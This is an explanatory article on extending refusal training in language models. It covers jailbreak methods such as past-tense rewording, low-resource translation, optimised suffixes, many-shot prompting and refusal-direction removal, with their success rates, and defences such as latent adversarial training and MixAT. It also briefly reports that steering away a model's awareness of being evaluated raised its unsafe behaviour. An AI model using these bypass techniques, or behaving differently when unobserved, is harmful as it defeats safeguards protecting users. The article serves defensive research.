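# Extending refusal training to internal states that prompts rarely reach

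## How refusal training works and where it stops working

Refusal training teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. Developers take a model that already predicts text well and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. These examples pair harmful requests with refusals. Developers usually also include ordinary requests paired with helpful answers, because a model trained on too many refusals starts to turn down harmless requests too.

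The trained model generally refuses requests that resemble its training examples, but it can fail to refuse others. A prompt that gets a harmful answer despite the training is called a jailbreak. As a model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers called internal states. One explanation for jailbreaks is that refusal training corrects the model's behaviour only at the states that the training prompts produce. Extending the training means making the model refuse harmful requests at other states too, including those that prompts rarely reach.

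### Past tense and translation

Rewording a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get past refusal training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that spans ten categories of harm, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one 20 times as a question about the past. They counted the attack on a request as successful if GPT-4 judged at least one of the 20 replies unsafe. They then repeated the experiment with the future tense.

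| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Allowing twenty tries raises these numbers, but on GPT-4o a single rewrite was enough for 57% of the requests. The results also depend on the judge. When Llama-3 70B judged the same attack, GPT-4o's figure was 65%. OpenAI's o1 models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, resisted the attack little better than the other models, though their answers often contained less usable detail. In summaries of that reasoning, the model acknowledged that a request might be harmful, but it often answered anyway because the question was about history.

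Models also refuse less often when harmful requests are translated into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into such languages and raised the bypass rate of a widely deployed model from under 1% to 79%. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusal in 23 languages on three open models from 2024. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages whose prompts follow phrasings a native speaker might use, reports that refusal rates fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those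 languages.

Whether newer models still fail in these ways depends on the model. Past-tense rewrites succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, before the targeted repair that *ASGuard* (2025) describes. Larger commercial models now mostly resist translation attacks. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026), a translation attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama-3 and on none to GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but a different way of disguising the request succeeded on 98% of requests to GPT-4o and 60% to Claude Sonnet 4. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) also concludes that translation alone no longer works well as an attack. However, success rose by about 30% in isiXhosa and isiZulu when human translators replaced machine translation, so some of the apparent safety was due to bad translation.

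Jailbreak success rates are generally falling. In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods succeeded less often against the newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), the strongest class of attack, an adaptive search over prompts, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5. These rates are per attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying is more likely to succeed at least once.

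Some of this protection comes from separate filters that companies now place around their models, rather than from refusal training. In the tests reported in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), an input filter stopped 794 prompts to Claude Opus 5, while the model refused 790. Protection also varies by topic. A speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harms, and attributed the difference to where companies had invested.

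### From text to activations

Following a prompt through the model helps explain why a change of tense or language can matter so much. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In Llama-3 8B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers.

The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some details, as

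$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. The attention step (Attn) brings in information from the same position and all earlier ones. The second step, a small neural network (MLP), processes each position separately. Both steps add their output to the stream. The resulting vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, and "internal state" in this subject nearly always means activations.

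After the last layer, the model turns the final position's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Chat software puts a few fixed marker tokens between the user's message and the reply. Researchers who study refusal often measure activations at these markers because they come just before the reply and their activations can depend on the whole request.

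Changing a request from the present tense to the past tense changes its tokens and therefore its activations. A well-trained model maps many paraphrases to similar activations in its middle layers, which is a large part of why refusal training on a few phrasings carries over to others. However, the training is not guaranteed to carry over to every phrasing.

### What the training loss constrains

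In its simplest form, refusal training adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{t}\log p_\theta\big(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}\big).$$

$D$ is the set of training pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a request and $y$ is the reply the developers want, either a refusal if the request is harmful or a helpful answer if it is not. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of that reply, given the request and the reply so far. The loss is high when the model gives the desired reply a low probability, and each training step changes the weights slightly to make that reply more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which also relies on a supplied set of prompts. The model generates its own replies to these prompts, and training reinforces the ones that score well.

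A request affects this loss only through the activations it produces. Two sets of weights that give identical probabilities on every pair in $D$ have the same loss, even if one model refuses a past-tense request outside $D$ and the other answers it. The model's behaviour on an unseen prompt therefore depends on how it generalises. All prompts pass through the same weights, so a change that produces refusal at one activation tends to produce it at similar ones, but the loss does not specify how far this extends.

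*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) puts this in statistical terms. Training minimises the average loss over a finite sample, the empirical risk, while developers care about the average loss over everything people might write, the population risk. Language is too varied for a small fixed sample to represent all of it. The paper makes this argument about adversarial training, which also searches for the worst small disturbance around each training example. This search makes the model more robust near its examples but does nothing about prompts far from all of them. R2D2, which has the worst figures in the table above, fits that description. Its developers trained it against one class of automatically optimised attack, but past-tense questions still succeeded on 98% of requests.

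A retraining experiment by Andriushchenko and Flammarion supports this account. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, the success rate of past-tense attacks fell from 74% to zero, so the model could easily learn the missing refusals and apply them to requests it had not trained on. But refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%, and they reached 61% when refusals made up 30% of the mix. With only 2% refusals in the mix, attack success fell to 24% and refusals of borderline harmless requests rose only to 6%.

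### The refusal direction

If training acts on activations, one can ask what refusal looks like there. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each they ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the marker tokens after the instruction, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r^{(l)}_i = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x^{(l)}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x^{(l)}_i .$$

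The sums run over the activations of each instruction at layer $l$ and position $i$. This gives one candidate vector for every layer and marker position. The refusal direction is the candidate that, on a separate set of instructions, most affected refusal while changing other behaviour least. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies a close variant of this method to Qwen3-8B, averaging over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not.

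Researchers tested whether the direction matters by removing it and by adding it. To remove it, they set each activation's component along the direction to zero, at all layers and positions. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests then refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. The size of the drop varies with the model and test set. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, found that Llama-2-7B-chat still refused about 20% of 520 requests after removal. Adding the direction at a single layer made models refuse harmless instructions. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

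Removing the direction had little effect on the models' general abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. In these models, then, refusal depends on a small part of the internal state, and disabling that part leaves the rest working as usual. Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal, or might have no neat interpretation at all.

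Removing the refusal direction requires access to the model's internals, which an ordinary user does not have, but prompts can also push activations away from that direction. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, compared three models' activations on harmful requests with and without four kinds of jailbreak. On average, the jailbreaks moved activations against the refusal direction. When Yu and colleagues reset that component to its usual value for harmful requests, the attacks mostly stopped working. This is better evidence than the comparison alone that the shift helps the jailbreaks work.

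Aziz and colleagues found a milder version of this in translated requests. A harmfulness direction computed from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, usually well, but the harmful prompts scored lower on it and often fell short of the range where the model refuses. Adding more of the direction restored refusal in many cases, though the model still answered some prompts. For low-resource languages, at least, a shared representation is apparently not enough, and the activation must also reach the range where training has taught the model to refuse. This fits poorly with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's guess that refusal carries over between languages because translations share internal representations, while different tenses do not.

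Later work found more than one relevant direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found cones in which every direction controls refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, but steering along any of them (adding its vector while the model runs) produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

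### Coverage and the other measures

An invented example helps define the usual measures. A developer tests a model on 100 requests in the past tense, of which 80 are harmful and 20 are harmless but resemble the harmful ones.

The model refuses 60 of the 80 harmful requests, so its coverage of this set (the share it still refuses) is 75%. It gives harmful answers to 16, so the attack success rate is 20%. The other four replies are off-topic or garbled. The model also refuses two of the 20 harmless requests, an over-refusal rate of 10%.

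If the developer had included past-tense examples in the training data, testing the model on the past tense would show only that it had learned what it was taught. A fairer test would use a held-out attack, which is a class of attack not used to train the defence, such as translation in this case. The past tense was a held-out attack for R2D2.

Coverage and attack success need not add up to 100%, because some replies, like the four garbled ones, neither refuse nor comply. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from four small models and classed only 40% as genuine refusals. In about half, the model switched to another language or failed to produce a proper answer. A model can therefore look safe because it fails to understand requests, and that apparent safety can disappear as the model improves.

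The attack success rate also depends on how the developer counts repeated attempts. If the developer sends each of the 80 requests five times, the share of harmful replies among all 400 may stay at 20% while the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply rises to, say, 30%. Luo and Han list both measures among those in use.

The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored the same low-resource-language attacks in two ways. Keyword matching, which looks for stock phrases in the reply, gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following a stricter scoring guide gave 2.7%. Success rates from different papers are therefore comparable only if the judge and the number of tries match.

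### Four families of remedy

Data augmentation adds rewritten, translated or machine-generated prompts to the training set, so that ordinary refusal training reaches more internal states. Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the model's activations that make it comply with harmful requests, and trains it to refuse despite them. Other perturbation methods choose the change by a rule instead, for instance by removing the refusal direction during training. Circuit breakers train the model to divert internal states that lead towards harmful output before the output appears, whatever prompt produced those states.

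## Deciding which internal states need covering

A model has infinitely many possible activations at each layer, and most of them would never occur in any conversation. A developer extending refusal training to more of these activations has to choose which ones to cover. Separating them into three sets makes that choice easier.

Ordinary states are the activations that everyday requests and refusal-training prompts produce. The rarely reached region holds activations that some prompts produce but that seldom occur in training or normal use. A request in Khmer or a machine-optimised string of symbols may put the model there. Steering-only states are activations that no prompt produces and that arise only when someone changes activations directly, as in steering.

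Who can produce these states depends on whether the developer has published the model's weights.

| Set | What produces it | Who can reach it with closed weights | Who can reach it with open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states | Everyday prompts | Any user | Anyone |
| Rarely reached region | Unusual prompts | Any user who finds such a prompt | Anyone, and the weights make the search easier |
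| Steering-only states | Changes to activations | The developer | Anyone who can run the model |

The developer of a closed model can still steer its activations as a test. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) recounts that Anthropic used steering to suppress a Claude model's awareness of being evaluated. Unsafe behaviour rose from near zero in standard tests to 8% in one trial. It is unclear whether any prompt could have the same effect, so such a result is hard to interpret for a model that outsiders reach only through text.

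### Why a steered activation almost never matches a prompt

Mishra and colleagues prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering does. Their argument starts from the fact that a model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts. Even without a length limit, the prompts would be countable, meaning they could be listed one after another. The space of activations is continuous, so prompts produce only scattered points in it, with gaps between them.

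The argument also relies on a result about injectivity. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that transformers almost surely have this property: different prompts lead to different activations at the last token. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, they consider the squared distance between the activations as a function of the weights $\theta$:

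$$D(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta)\rVert^2 .$$

The usual components of a transformer make $D$ real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. A single setting of the weights at which the two prompts give different activations rules out the first case, and Nikolaou and colleagues construct one. Random initial weights therefore miss the zero set with probability one. They also prove that gradient descent does not move the weights onto it.

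The experimental results are consistent with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. They also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from its activations. At each position, it tries vocabulary tokens until one reproduces the observed activation, then moves to the next position.

Mishra and colleagues extend the proof to steering. They write the steered activation at position $i$ as

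$$h^{\text{steer}}_i = F\big(h^{\text{steer}}_{<i},\, s_i;\,\theta\big) + \lambda v .$$

Here $F$ is the model's normal computation from the earlier activations and the current token $s_i$, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The map from prompts to activations is surjective onto the steered states if every $h^{\text{steer}}_i$ equals the activation $h'_k$ that some other prompt produces at position $k$. The paper shows that this map is not surjective for three kinds of steering vector.

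- If $v$ is random, the probability of a match is zero. Counting does most of the work here, since a random point has no chance of landing on a countable set.
- If $v$ is a difference between two averages, like the refusal direction, it depends on the same weights as the activations, so chance alone does not settle the matter. Mishra and colleagues again find weights at which the two activations differ, and the rest of the argument carries over.
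- If someone chooses $v$ on purpose so that $h^{\text{steer}}_i = h'_k$, the match holds at that position but almost surely fails at the next one.

The proof for averages assumes that no token appears at the same position in every prompt used to compute an average. Chat software violates this condition as worded because it puts the same marker tokens around every message. The conclusion probably still holds, because the paper subtracts one average from the other, which cancels the shared markers.

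All of this applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) looked for coinciding activations in Llama-3 and Qwen models. He found none at full precision or when activations were rounded to 8 bits, but found a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Mishra and colleagues exclude rounding from their theorem, but they saw the same experimental pattern in a Llama model with 4-bit weights as in the original.

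### Tests on three small models

Nobody can search every prompt, so Mishra and colleagues tested the claim in more limited ways. They used three instruction-tuned models with between 0.5 and about 1 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They steered each model against the refusal direction on ten harmful requests, and towards an "evil" persona on ten questions about topics such as career advice.

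SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt because no token in the vocabulary came close to reproducing the activation. When the researchers made the algorithm accept the nearest token anyway, it usually rebuilt the original request word for word, and the model responded to that request as it normally would. This held even at high steering strength in the models where they varied the strength.

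SIPIT assumes that the prompt it seeks has the same length as the original. To test prompts of other lengths, the researchers used many-shot prompting, which puts examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the real request. They used up to 64 examples and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. In the Llama model, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though the model often stopped refusing with 32 or 64 examples. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the distance rose only slightly or stayed flat.

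Mishra and colleagues conclude that many-shot prompting and steering defeat refusal by different mechanisms. The evidence is only suggestive, because a long context changes activations whatever it contains. A comparison with harmless examples of the same length would show how much of the added distance is related to refusal.

In one of their smaller tests, they gave the Llama model its own steered reply and asked it to repeat the text. The model repeated it verbatim, but its activations at those words still differed from the steered ones, so the same output can come from different internal states.

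### Near misses

The theorem rules out an exact match, but developers care about behaviour, and a model usually behaves alike at two nearly equal activations. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close a match can be to future work. The answer matters a great deal for safety, as an invented example with two-dimensional activations shows.

Suppose a model refuses whenever the first coordinate of its activation is above 0.5. A harmful request produces the activation (0.80, 0.30). Steering subtracts $\sqrt{0.2}$, about 0.447, from the first coordinate, which moves the activation to about (0.353, 0.30), so the model complies.

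In one version of this model, prompts produce every point whose coordinates are multiples of 0.01. No prompt produces the steered point, because its first coordinate is irrational. But some prompt produces (0.35, 0.30), less than 0.003 away, and the model complies there too, so steering has in effect revealed a jailbreak.

In another version, prompts produce only the grid points whose first coordinate is at least 0.60. The nearest of these to the steered point is (0.60, 0.30), about 0.247 away, and the model refuses there. No prompt can jailbreak this model. The non-surjectivity theorem holds in both versions.

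The missing quantity is the distance from the steered activation to the nearest one that a prompt produces,

$$\delta = \min_{s'} \lVert h^{\text{steer}} - h(s')\rVert .$$

The theorem shows that $\delta > 0$. If the probability of compliance changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then its value at the nearest prompt-reachable state, a distance $\delta$ away, is within $L\delta$ of its value at the steered state. When $L\delta$ is small, some prompt works almost as well as steering. A large $L\delta$ doesn't settle whether such a prompt exists, because the bound no longer guarantees similar behaviour. In a real model, the comparison would also have to cover every token position that later computation reads.

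Exact matching is so strict that a prompt can fail to reproduce its own activations. Processing prompts in batches introduces tiny numerical differences, so activations may differ between runs of the same prompt, with no visible effect on what the model writes. In the same paper, Mishra and colleagues therefore accepted a token as a match when its distance was about ten times smaller than the next best token's.

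The steered activations in their experiments were much further off than this. But SIPIT checks one token at a time after a prefix it has already fixed, so a prompt with quite different wording could have a closer activation. The smallest distance between the activations of any two of Nikolaou and colleagues' 100,000 prompts was 0.001 in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. Adding prompts to the sample could only reduce these distances.

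Overall distance may also be the wrong measure. In the inversion tests, the activations SIPIT found nearest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original request, which the model refused even though it complied from the steered activations. In the many-shot tests, the model complied from activations that were further away. Refusal depends heavily on a few directions, so nearby activations can lie on opposite sides of the refusal threshold, and distant ones can lie on the same side.

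A prompt might therefore reproduce what steering does without reproducing the activation. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove a limited version of this for a single attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention step. Under certain conditions, adding the right vector to one existing token's activation gives the head exactly the output that an extra prompt token would have given. If the vector stays fixed while the activation reading from that context changes, the error grows at most in proportion to that activation's distance from the set where the match is exact. They do not prove the equivalence for a whole model.

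*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) notes that the effect of an added prompt on a reply's activations can always be written as a change added to them. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this change depends on the prompt and on the words generated so far. A prompt can thus shift activations in roughly the same direction as a steering vector while producing activations that differ from the steered ones at each token. If a model fails under steering, the developer has reason to look for a prompt with the same effect, and the non-surjectivity theorem does not make that search pointless.

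### If the input need not be text

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It proves that GPT-style transformers are almost always surjective, meaning that for any output, some input produces it.

Their proof uses a feature that the simplified layer equations in the previous section left out. Modern transformers normalise a vector before each attention or MLP step, so that the step has the form $g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, where $\mathrm{LN}$ is the normalisation. To produce a chosen output $y$, one needs an input that satisfies

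$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Normalisation bounds its output, so the norm of $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$ never exceeds some constant $M$. The right-hand side therefore maps a ball of radius $\lVert y\rVert + M + 1$ into itself. Since it is also continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that it has at least one fixed point, which is the required input. The same argument applies to whole sequences and to stacked layers.

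The two results are compatible because they allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab let the attacker set the input embeddings to any real numbers. As a demonstration, they found embeddings that made GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article. A text prompt, however, can only select from the model's fixed list of token embeddings, and they note that their theorem does not directly apply to attacks through prompts.

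Someone who runs an open model can feed it such embeddings. So, at least in principle, no amount of safety training on this architecture can remove every input that leads an open model to a harmful output. The theorem does not show that such inputs are easy to find. Mishra and colleagues optimised up to 15 free vectors placed in front of a request and could not reproduce the steered reply. However, the surjectivity result needs freedom at every position, not only in a prefix. A developer of an open model can still make harmful inputs harder to find, but can only cover changes up to some size.

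### Where jailbreaks land

For closed models, the internal states that prompts rarely reach matter most, and known jailbreaks are the best available sample of them. Several groups have recorded the activations that jailbreaks produce. They disagree about the details, partly because many used few prompts.

*Shaping the Safety Boundaries* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) is the largest of these analyses. The study used 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts, with jailbreaks from seven attack methods, and recorded the last token's activation in each layer of Vicuna-7B, an open chat model from 2023. Activations for harmful requests that the model refused formed a cluster. Jailbreaks moved the activations out of this cluster into separate regions, mainly in the early and middle layers, and fewer than 40% of jailbreak activations stayed inside it.

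Gao and colleagues describe the edge of the cluster as a closed "safety boundary". To estimate its position, they shifted the activations of harmful requests in random directions. With no shift, the defence succeeded more than 99% of the time. Success fell as the shift grew, and at the first layer it dropped sharply between distances of 10 and 20. Deeper layers needed larger shifts. A random shift almost surely produces a steering-only state, so this test finds states where refusal fails but doesn't show that a prompt can reach them. The evidence that prompts can reach such states comes from the recorded jailbreaks.

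They also repeated earlier studies with more data. With 100 prompts of each type, a straight line separated harmful from harmless activations, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. With 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, a straight line no longer separated the two, and about half of the jailbreaks were grouped with the harmful requests. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) used 150 prompts per category, so its different result calls for caution. In Llama-2-7B, it found that successful jailbreaks resembled harmless requests at layer 5 and harmful ones by layer 15. The models also differ, so both findings may be right.

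Jailbreaks produced by automatic optimisation are an extreme case. These attacks use the model's gradients to choose tokens, and the resulting text often looks like nonsense. *Between the Bars* found that these prompts were highly out-of-distribution for the model, even compared with baselines of very similar meaning. Their activations were also distinct enough for unsupervised methods to separate them from the baselines without labels. Prompts can reach these states, but ordinary use would hardly ever produce them, and a training set of natural requests is unlikely to come near them.

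Some jailbreaks are less conspicuous. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes the changes as subtle and localised, on top of otherwise normal processing. In *TERM* (2026), plots of Llama-3.1-8B's internal states show families of jailbreaks spread over several regions, some of which overlap with harmless prompts. The paper treats these plots as qualitative evidence only. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make separate groups appear to overlap.

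Different jailbreaks seem to push activations in related directions. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) computed a "jailbreak vector" for each of several attack types by averaging the difference between activations with and without the jailbreak. Across four models that were easy to jailbreak, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Subtracting one type's vector made the models refuse many jailbreaks of other types, while subtracting a random vector of equal length had much less effect. In most of the models, the vectors also pointed away from the harmfulness direction, but removing the component along that direction reduced their similarity only a little, so the attacks share something besides making a request look harmless.

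Attacks can shift internal states in a shared direction and still leave them scattered, because the requests start from different places and the shift vectors are far from identical. At a cosine of 0.5, two vectors are 60 degrees apart, and the component of each perpendicular to the other is 87% as long as the full vector. Training only along the common direction would therefore miss much of what distinguishes one attack from another, while trying to cover each known cluster separately would miss attacks that land outside those clusters.

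### The model that resisted a prompt attack but not steering

Mishra and colleagues showed that results for prompts and steering can differ greatly. They used 572 harmful requests to test Llama-3-8B and a version of it that had undergone latent adversarial training. A simple prompt-side attack fixed the beginning of the model's reply, and a steering attack worked against the refusal direction.

| Model | No attack | Prompt-side attack | Steering |
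|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B after latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

The training cut the prompt-side attack's success rate to zero but prevented few of the steering attack's successes, leaving its rate at 91%. Both figures come from a crude judge that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The zero is still fairly reassuring, since every reply must have contained such a phrase. The 91% is less certain because steering can produce garbled text, which also contains no refusal, so it is an upper estimate of how often the model gave a harmful answer.

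The zero success rate also applies to only one attack. If the 572 requests were a random sample, zero successes would put the true success rate for that attack and that kind of request below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but would not bound the rate for translation, many-shot prompting or an optimised string. The comparison shows that a model can fail under steering and still resist a particular prompt attack, not that it resists prompts in general.

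Results from Llama-2-7B may explain the 91%. Abbas and colleagues compared the model's activations on harmful and harmless requests and found that latent adversarial training concentrated the difference between them. Two components accounted for about 74% of its variance, compared with about 54% in the original model. After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the latently trained model refused 16.9% of harmful requests and the original refused 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. A third model, trained against changes to its input embeddings, still refused 38.1%. If the same concentration occurs in Llama-3-8B, one vector would capture most of the training's effect, and removing it would undo most of the protection.

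Mishra and colleagues argue from results like these that evaluators should report weaknesses to prompts and to steering separately. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives a reason not to separate them completely. It tested methods for removing harmful capabilities against five attacks on the input and six that change activations or weights. The success of the internal attacks predicted the success of held-out input attacks, though it tended to overestimate it.

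These positions conflict less than they appear to. Across many defences, weakness inside the model can go along with weakness to prompts, even if one model is an exception. In the Llama-3-8B comparison, steering also gives a conservative estimate, but 91% against an observed zero is too loose to be of much use. Nor does steering help rank the six other models that Mishra and colleagues tested by their safety against prompts. It succeeded in at least 98% of cases on all of them, while the prompt-side attack's success rate ranged from 77.4% on a small Gemma model to 99.7% on a small Qwen one. Limiting the size of the steering might make the test more informative.

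### Choosing the target set

A workable rule is to cover the states that the expected attackers can produce, along with a margin around them. For a sample $S$ of harmful requests in many forms, the target set at one layer and position is

$$T_\varepsilon = \{\, h : \lVert h - h(s)\rVert \le \varepsilon \ \text{for some } s \in S \,\}.$$

Almost every point in $T_\varepsilon$ is a steering-only state. Training on these points can still help a closed model, because prompts outside the sample may produce activations within the margin. How much it helps depends on how many of those prompts do, which the developer can check with held-out attacks. Refusal depends more on some directions than on others, so the margin should be wider along directions in which jailbreaks are known to move activations, and narrow where it would include many harmless requests.

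If the weights are closed, $S$ should include activations from unusual prompts as well as ordinary ones, and the developer should judge the training by how well the model withstands prompts. When steering exposes a failure outside $S$, the developer should search for a prompt that causes the same behaviour, even if the activation differs. If a serious search finds one, its activation should be added to $S$. If not, the failure is a lower priority than known jailbreaks but still a possible weakness.

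If a model's weights are open or might leak, the target set should also include the states that practical steering attacks produce, such as those with the refusal direction removed. Even if refusal training fully covered these states, an attacker with the weights could still retrain the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* reports that 16 or fewer steps of fine-tuning undid leading methods for removing harmful knowledge. The developer of an open model should therefore test it against fine-tuning as well as steering before relying on refusal training for protection.

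## Adding training examples that resemble rare prompts

The simplest way to extend refusal to more internal states is to add training prompts that produce them. A developer takes harmful requests that the model already refuses, rewrites them in a form it handles badly, such as the past tense or Khmer, and pairs each rewrite with a refusal. The developer then adds harmless requests in the same form with helpful answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse every request in that form, and fine-tunes the model on the mixture.

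Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed most of this procedure when they retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo on past-tense refusals, but they used general conversations instead of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. That may be one reason the retrained model refused so many more borderline harmless requests.

Such repairs carry over better to new requests than to new forms of prompt. In the same paper, optimised suffixes (strings that an algorithm tunes to defeat refusal) worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of those to the newer GPT-4o, even though past-tense rewrites still worked on most requests to GPT-4o.

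Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) give a more direct comparison in *MixAT*. They tested several versions of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, on 40 harmful requests. The versions included R2D2 and one they trained on paraphrases that use persuasion techniques.

| Training added to Zephyr-7B | Success of optimised suffixes | Success of persuasive paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 87.5% |
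| Optimised suffixes (R2D2) | 0% | 65% |
| Persuasive paraphrases | 55% | 2.5% |

Each kind of training nearly eliminated the attack it targeted, but the other attack still worked on more than half of the requests. The training helped a little against the other attack, whose success rate fell by more than 20 points in both cases.

The benefit is probably so uneven because the model can often fit the added examples by learning a cue specific to the new form, without having to learn to recognise harm in general. A developer who adds one form at a time therefore needs to know which forms attackers will use.

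### Combining paraphrases with embedding perturbations

MixAT covers a wider area around each training example. It starts from a paraphrase and then applies an embedding perturbation, which shifts the token embeddings in whatever direction makes a harmful reply most likely. If $R(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of a request $x$, the training inputs have the form

$$\hat{x} = x' + \delta, \qquad x' \in R(x), \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

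Here $x'$ is the paraphrase's embeddings and $\delta$ is the perturbation. This amounts to the target set $T_\varepsilon$ from the previous section, built at the embedding layer from a sample that includes paraphrases. By default, half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from plain requests. The loss lowers the probability of a harmful reply and raises the probability of a refusal, and another term preserves answers to ordinary prompts.

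Dékány and colleagues compared MixAT with a version that alternates between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed plain requests. On Llama-3-8B, at least one attack in their test set succeeded on 37.5% of requests after the alternating version and on 25% after MixAT. The difference is only five requests out of 40, but Zephyr-7B showed a gap in the same direction. When they generated all the adversarial examples once, from the original model, instead of regenerating them during training, the 25% rose to 52.5%. Examples that defeat the original model are apparently no longer the hardest ones once the model has changed.

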